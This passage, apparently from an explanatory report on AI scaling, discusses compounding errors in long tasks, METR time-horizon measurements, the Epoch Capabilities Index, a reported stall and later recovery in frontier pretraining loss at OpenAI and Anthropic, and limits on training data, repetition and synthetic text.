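When p is near 1, H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Step accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% give lengths of about 69, 138 and 277. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that progress can appear to slow on short tests while models become able to do much longer, and perhaps much more valuable, work. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, had used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue that errors must accumulate until long outputs fail.

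Whether a small fall in error seems like a small or a large gain in ability depends partly on how much failure a user will accept. A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task about 50% of the time and a 22-step task about 80% of the time. If the whole task must succeed 99% of the time, it can have only one step.

The formula doesn't show how much compute it takes to lower the error rate, either. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the length would take the same 50 to 90 times the compute as halving that loss. Nobody has established that errors fall in this way, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. Compounding alone therefore doesn't mean that a little extra compute will produce a large gain in ability.

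Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave over many steps with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested two families of open models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish, though neither family had more than four sizes to compare. But even the best model's chance of having made no mistakes fell below one half within 15 turns. Under the formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fall that far.

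Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To test whether the cause was the conversation's growing length or its content, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, though the drop almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But every model, including the largest, went on to make more mistakes when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This probably happens because pretraining rewards plausible continuations of text, and the most plausible continuation of a string of mistakes includes another mistake.

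So these models' errors are not independent, which supports the pessimists. Training models through RL to reason before answering, and giving them more inference compute to do so, fixed the problem, while making the network larger did not. Models from the same family trained this way kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns also helped the models without reasoning, but this works only when the current total is all a model needs to remember. Asking models to recheck their previous totals gave mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced new errors.

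Reasoning also let models do more additions in one turn. Without it, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not reliably add more than about six numbers. When reasoning models were required to be 80% accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Taking a majority vote among many short answers, with a similar number of tokens, helped far less.

Keeping a running total is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Real work has more ways to go wrong, but it also gives a model chances to detect and undo errors, and their score gave no credit for such corrections. They judged that between 20% and 48% of annotated failures from three more realistic tests resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating a search that had already failed.

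### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures long tasks directly instead of inferring their length from single steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed experienced people on tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. The length of a task is the time a person needs, however long the AI takes. METR then fits a curve for each model:

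probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which that probability is 80%.

By Lee's account, GPT-3.5 had a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, and o1 (December 2024) about 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, revised the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a similar method on a separate set of machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, but a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6. The doubling time seems to vary less between sets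 of tasks than the horizon itself does.

These figures show how fast ability grows per year, but they don't isolate how much each additional FLOP contributes, because developers also improved their methods and devoted more resources to reasoning between one model and the next.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May 2026 that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph built on it does not address reliability. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, gave that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. But the 80% horizon has risen too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026.

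An agent's horizon shrinks when a user demands more reliability, by an amount that depends on how failures arise. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute that a task would take a human, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth as long.

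Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about four. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about ten, so its success falls off much more gradually than a constant failure rate would imply. One reason may be that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of those tasks, the 50% figure reflects uncertainty about which tasks the model can do rather than an even chance of success on each attempt.

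At high reliability, the estimated horizon depends greatly on the choice of curve. From the same 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, Ord's rule gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's fitted curve, if extended that far, gives about 20 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

### Why the 2026 estimates are so uncertain

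The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public problems about optimising code.

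The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, staff estimate its length, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that this is more common for long tasks. When times are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%.

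Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the fitted curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% one, but stayed within the original interval. The data therefore support a large improvement over earlier models much better than they support the specific figure of 12 hours.

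In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also included work that is harder to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

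Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too contrived, and the human sample too small and biased, for us to infer much about real work from the trend. Naam used records from inside AI companies to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Both are far below the several hours that benchmark trends imply, which supports part of Witkin's argument.

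But the records also show rapid improvement. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate on the shorter tasks. Staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

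### Combining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation by joining tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI assigns every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then fits all of these at once to the published scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Old and new models rarely take all the same tests, but they can be compared through intermediate models that share tests with both. A saturated benchmark barely affects the ranking of the best models, because its curve is nearly flat at their level. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

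On a given benchmark, each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor. Steady improvement in this sense appears as a straight line on the index, even as scores on any single test flatten. The fitting cannot show whether an extra point is equally useful at every level. Naam reports that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Linear growth on the index can therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

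Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Under Naam's conversion between the two measures, that would double the 80% horizon about every four months.

Companies' own versions of such indexes also show no slowdown. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's internal index had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, but warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check.

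## Did the pretraining of frontier models stall?

Late in 2024, news outlets reported that pretraining, which had driven most earlier progress, was no longer producing worthwhile gains at the leading companies, even as the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising quickly. Both could be true, because developers had just found other ways to improve a model. Companies kept the losses of their frontier models (the most capable of their day) secret, so for two years outsiders had to judge from leaks, product launches and guesses about compute. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, and Microsoft and Anthropic soon followed.

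### The case for a stall

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4. As Obsolete recounts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May to expect a significant improvement on the last flagship. Employees who tried the finished Orion found it better than earlier models, but the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion was better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding, and it would probably cost more to run. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good new text. Companies were filling the gap with AI-generated text, which made the new model too similar to the old ones.

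Reuters then reported delays and disappointing results at several major companies trying to beat GPT-4. It also quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most influential believers in scaling, who said that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Obsolete pointed out that Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its competitors and stood to gain if people believed him. A year later, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform AI. He wanted a return to research, using very large computers.

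The idea spread quickly. By January 2025, Caputo (2025) was arguing in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing new AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI, just as evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a cool reception. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster.

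Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from unfairly comparing its improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team on its naming convention, in which each whole number stands for about a hundred times the compute. Half a number then stands for about ten times, since two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so a smaller improvement was to be expected from GPT-4.5.

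GPT-4.5 did well against other models without reasoning. It scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, which was released nine months earlier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year, so the 10-point gain equals more than a year and a half of progress. But o1, a reasoning model with no better pretraining than GPT-4o, had already scored 142.5. Buyers had little reason to pay for a huge model that was worse than o1 at many tasks.

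GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was likely the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP if OpenAI had kept to its convention. Other companies had also limited their training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The industry's largest training runs grew fivefold a year over the same period but did not produce clearly better models.

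In March 2026, Marcus's *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* added two cases. Meta's newest model was good but fell short of Mark Zuckerberg's hopes, and Elon Musk had admitted that his company xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding. Marcus called these two of the most expensive scientific experiments in history and said that both had failed. But they are poor experiments, because a test of scaling needs at least figures for the compute and the resulting loss, and ideally two runs that differ only in size. Musk was also talking about a company that most of its founders had left, and such a company could fail for many reasons unrelated to scaling.

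Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is better evidence for Marcus's view. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that rivals had better methods. If so, a very large training run could not make up for weaker methods. That supports the title of Marcus's essay, but it doesn't mean the extra scale added nothing.

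### Too few chips, and cheaper gains elsewhere

Companies may have stopped enlarging their pretraining runs for reasons that had little to do with returns. First, they didn't have enough chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them. Scaling up from GPT-4 gives a much larger number. Leaked data suggest that GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. A hundred times the compute in the same period would have taken 2.5 million of those chips, or about 800,000 newer ones, which are roughly three times as fast. So a model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have needed between two fifths of OpenAI's chips and more than all of them.

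OpenAI also needed its chips for other work. By one estimate, 44% of its compute went to answering users' requests and much of the rest to experiments. Most companies would also have had to split a run of that size across several sites, which is less efficient. According to Transformer, xAI's data centre in Memphis was probably the only single site large enough. You considers the old pace unrealistic anyway, because making models a hundred times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold every year.

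The other reason is that developers had found a better use for compute. Until late 2024, they typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made later training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that developers using these techniques could match an older model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million.

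Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model. But the techniques needed a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. They also needed new training material. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and could not wait, so it applied the techniques to a smaller model and released that as GPT-5.

This account partly supports the critics, because a company that moves money from pretraining to something else has concluded that the next dollar will help more there. But that can be true even if pretraining works as well as it did before. If tripling a $2 million budget helps as much as tripling a $200 million one, a sensible developer will triple the small budget first. GPT-5's modest compute is therefore weak evidence that the returns to pretraining had changed.

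Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary because spending on later training was growing so fast that it would soon rival the cost of pretraining. Later training would then no longer be the cheaper way to improve models. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If pretraining had run out of improvements, the loss should barely move once companies put effort back into it, whereas the loss should start to fall again if companies had only been short of chips and busy elsewhere.

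### OpenAI's loss history

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, to support a proposal that AI developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can better monitor their models. All 13 losses were measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. The GPT-4.5 team had already called this codebase its best test, because the code is not on the internet and so cannot have been in the training data. According to Lockwood, team members joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

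In the text of Pachocki's post, OpenAI gives rounded losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The more exact figures below come from IT之家 and from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), two Chinese reports on charts that Anthropic published in December. The last column converts each loss into a probability, e^(−loss), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next tokens.

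| Model | Year | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models hardly improved on this test for almost three years. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter thezvi that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was still close to GPT-4, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 is about 0.15, nearly twice the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

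In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. METR's other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

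Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, which made the first ChatGPT possible. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, and OpenAI later developed this ability into its reasoning models. What he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and solutions started to arrive one after another when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further abilities of this kind between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

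Pachocki matched these abilities to loss levels afterwards, and he stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz accepts his account of events but doubts it shows that lower loss caused the abilities. Over the same years, the loss fell, later training improved and models reasoned for longer, so a jump in mathematical ability that coincided with a lower loss may owe much to the other two changes.

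### Is the fall an artefact?

thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the losses produced the shape of the chart. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible.

A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may explain part of the apparent stall. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, with about twice as many different tokens, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the text is split. Suppose that GPT-4 reads a file as 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, a total of 910. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 910/950, or 0.96. Without a correction, the chart would therefore understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

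The first tokenizer switch could not explain the fall in 2026, which came long after GPT-4o. A second switch could explain it, but only if the newest tokenizer split the code into smaller pieces. To account for the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2, the newest tokenizer would have to produce about 19% more tokens from the same text. That would make every answer slower and more expensive, so OpenAI would have had little reason to do it.

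Microsoft's result also counts against a pure artefact. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that its model MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on the same code, using OpenAI's tokenizer. That is close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and well below the 0.90 or so where OpenAI had been stuck. A second company, then, had also moved past that level, though a single figure says nothing about how fast Microsoft was improving. Suleyman suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead:

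bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

A byte is a fixed unit of computer storage, so the number of bytes in a text stays the same however a tokenizer divides it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, but every model is tested on the same sample, so unusually difficult code would raise all the losses together and leave the differences between them largely intact. A more serious risk is that OpenAI's researchers have spent years choosing training methods by their results on this test. That would favour methods that suit OpenAI's code in particular, and the loss on other text might fall by less.

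The test also contains only code, so a model trained on more code will do better on it even if it predicts everything else no better. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, writing that their loss on code is a poor measure of their general ability because of what they were trained on. OpenAI sells coding tools, so it may well have increased the share of code in its training data during 2026. If it did, that increase would explain some of the fall in loss.

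Broader measures of ability give some support to this worry. METR researchers found that neither the ECI nor METR's own index jumped to match the sudden fall in loss. In a note described by Techkoll, they hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that progress in this skill could have kept the indexes rising while the loss was flat. The indexes would then show no change of pace when the loss began to fall. A shift towards code in the training data would also fit these findings.

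### Did Anthropic's models show the same pattern?

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing the loss curve of its Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Claude 1's loss of 0.313, for example, doesn't mean that it predicts better than GPT-6.2.

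According to values listed by 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It stayed at 0.279 for the next two Sonnet models, until February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, later reached 0.237. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225.

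Anthropic therefore had a pause, but it was shorter and milder than OpenAI's, and the acceleration after it was smaller. Anthropic's loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model. Its rate of improvement roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose to about seven times its earlier rate. METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss has fallen faster this year, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of this difference to OpenAI's flat years, which make any recovery look steep.

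The long flat stretch in OpenAI's chart therefore seems to reflect one company's history more than a general limit on pretraining. Also, not every point on it is a separate attempt to improve pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's pretrained model. Models that share a pretrained model form a flat line even if a new pretraining run would have lowered the loss. GPT-4.5 was the one clear attempt in those years to pretrain on a much larger scale, and it lowered the loss.

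### Did more compute cause the fall?

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining continues to improve, but wishes its horizontal axis showed training compute instead of dates. A company may change its compute, data and methods between two dates, so a steep fall over time could come from a huge run, a better method or both.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check on whether extra compute alone explains the fall in loss. Suppose it used ten times the compute of GPT-4, judging by its name, and GPT-4o used up to three times as much as GPT-4. Then GPT-4.5 used at least three times the compute of GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If later increases in compute had lowered the loss at the same rate, the further drop of 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 would have taken over a hundred times the compute of GPT-4.5, or about 10²⁸ FLOP.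 Yet You did not expect even a 10²⁷ FLOP run before 2027. Under a power law, each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute, so the true requirement would be higher. These assumptions are crude, and GPT-4.5 may have been an inefficient run, but extra compute alone is very unlikely to account for the fall.

In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, reconstructs the events from public information. According to the post, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two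 years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then apply those improvements at once and use the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. On this reading, the sharp bend in the curve comes from using these accumulated improvements and capacity, and the new pace may not last.

gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as established fact. It fits the dates, and it also fits the reports of 2024, since a company that could not get its large runs to work would have had disappointed employees. Anthropic's figures point to methods as well, since it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

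Nobody outside these companies can yet tell how much of the improvement would have come from more compute alone. The curves also can't show how much reducible loss remains. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its test, except that it must be above zero. It should also be below the 0.732 that OpenAI's unreleased model has reached. If the floor were 0.5, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 would have removed a little over a third of the reducible loss. If it were 0.7, the same step would have removed about 70%, and the curve would soon have to flatten, though Pachocki expects each small gain near the floor to bring a large improvement in ability.

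Pretraining was therefore not exhausted. When OpenAI returned to it with better methods and more compute, the loss fell further than it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, OpenAI made little progress in pretraining from 2023 until late 2025, and enlarging a run without improving the method was a poor use of money compared with the alternatives. Sutskever took a similar position in 2024, when he told Reuters that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". This is a reason to look for better pretraining methods, and the evidence from 2026 indicates that some existed.

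## Will data and compute run short?

How much diminishing returns matter depends on how fast data and compute can keep growing. Since 2020, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year. At that pace, the 50- to 90-fold increase that halves the reducible loss takes less than three years. If growth slowed to two and a half times a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are now rising, it would take between four and five years. Larger models also need more training text, so a shortage of text could slow the fall in loss even if compute stayed plentiful.

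### How much text is there?

In June 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for models training usefully on good text more than once. The researchers projected the size of training datasets both by extending past growth and by calculating how much text the expected growth in compute would require. Together, the projections gave an 80% chance that the largest datasets would match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

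The date when training text runs out depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and data. If they follow the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the stock of text is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Epoch AI expected in 2028. But companies often go well past 20, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run afterwards. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about ten times the recommended ratio. At five times the ratio, developers would use the whole stock by 2027, and at a hundred times they would have used it by 2025.

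In 2022 Epoch AI expected developers to run out of high-quality text in 2024, which proved too pessimistic. Some OpenAI employees blamed a data shortage for Orion's results that year, but the company's loss still fell steeply in 2026. According to the 2024 paper, the forecast was wrong for two reasons. It assumed that about half of a good dataset must come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, but researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages can work better, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. They also found that several passes over the same text do little harm, which raised it by another two to five times.

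Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders can check the 2024 forecast only indirectly. IT之家 reports that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 58 trillion at Llama 3 70B's ratio. Even the larger figure is only a fifth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion, so Anthropic was probably not close to the limit. But Epoch AI finds that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, and at that pace a dataset of 58 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about 15 months.

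Specialised text runs out sooner. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that collections of mathematics, code and text in less common languages are often orders of magnitude smaller than what a large compute budget could use. Private messages would add a lot of text, but Epoch AI doubts that developers will use them at scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them.

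### What is a second reading worth?

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for how repeated text loses value:

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens in the dataset, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful as the dataset with those repeats. R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. The first few repeats are almost as useful as new text, but D′ cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), however long training goes on.

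If R* is 15, a model trained for ten passes (R = 9) over a dataset of 500 million tokens processes 5 billion tokens, which are worth about 3.9 billion new ones.

In this formula an extra pass is at worst useless. In practice it can do harm, because a network that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on unseen text rises. Researchers call this overfitting, and large networks are more prone to it because they have more room to memorise. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes, and added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version:

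L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(U(1 + R))ᵝ + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but every repeat adds to the last term. That term grows with model size, N, and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. P is a fitted constant. In the experiments, the harm from repetition grew faster than the number of repeats, which a version of the formula with more constants captures.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested the advice that each formula gives. With 500 million different tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they trained the model that each one recommended:

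| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff's formula | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| With the overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The best result came from a model three times the size of the first, with less than a third of the passes. This model was larger than any used to fit the formula, which makes the success more convincing. Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised favouring smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants that Muennighoff and colleagues took from other researchers' training runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the 2023 paper's own runs, the two analyses agreed.

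Developers can also make repetition less harmful with weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling every weight slightly towards zero during training. At ten times the usual strength, it cut P by about 70%. It slightly raises the loss of a model trained on each text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) treats data scarcity as a question of price. Its formula has separate penalties for too small a model, too little training, and too little distinct text for the model's size. If text is free, the best allocation is the Chinchilla split between model size and training data. As text becomes more expensive, it becomes better to buy less and repeat it more often in training. In 16 of 18 tests on larger runs or datasets than those used for fitting, the formula predicted the loss better than any rival formula.

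Bryant and Liu's formula also implies that, for a fixed amount of text, enlarging a model eventually makes its results worse, even with unlimited compute. In Epoch AI's simpler 2024 calculation, which did not include overfitting, the gains level off instead. Before they did, enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute. But both of the 2026 formulas rest on models far smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody has published a test at the larger scale.

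### Text written by models

Models can write as much text as anyone wants, so developers can also train on synthetic data (data generated by a model). The best-known danger is model collapse, in which each model in a series trains on the previous one's output and the models gradually lose much of what was in the original text.

Chance alone can start the process. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model has learned to reproduce it at that rate. If the model writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can any of its successors. Over the generations, rare facts disappear while common ones survive. Silicon Canals, a news site, describes a 2024 paper in *Nature* that found this pattern in experiments and in a mathematical analysis. The rarest material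 disappeared first, and later models became narrower and accumulated their predecessors' errors.

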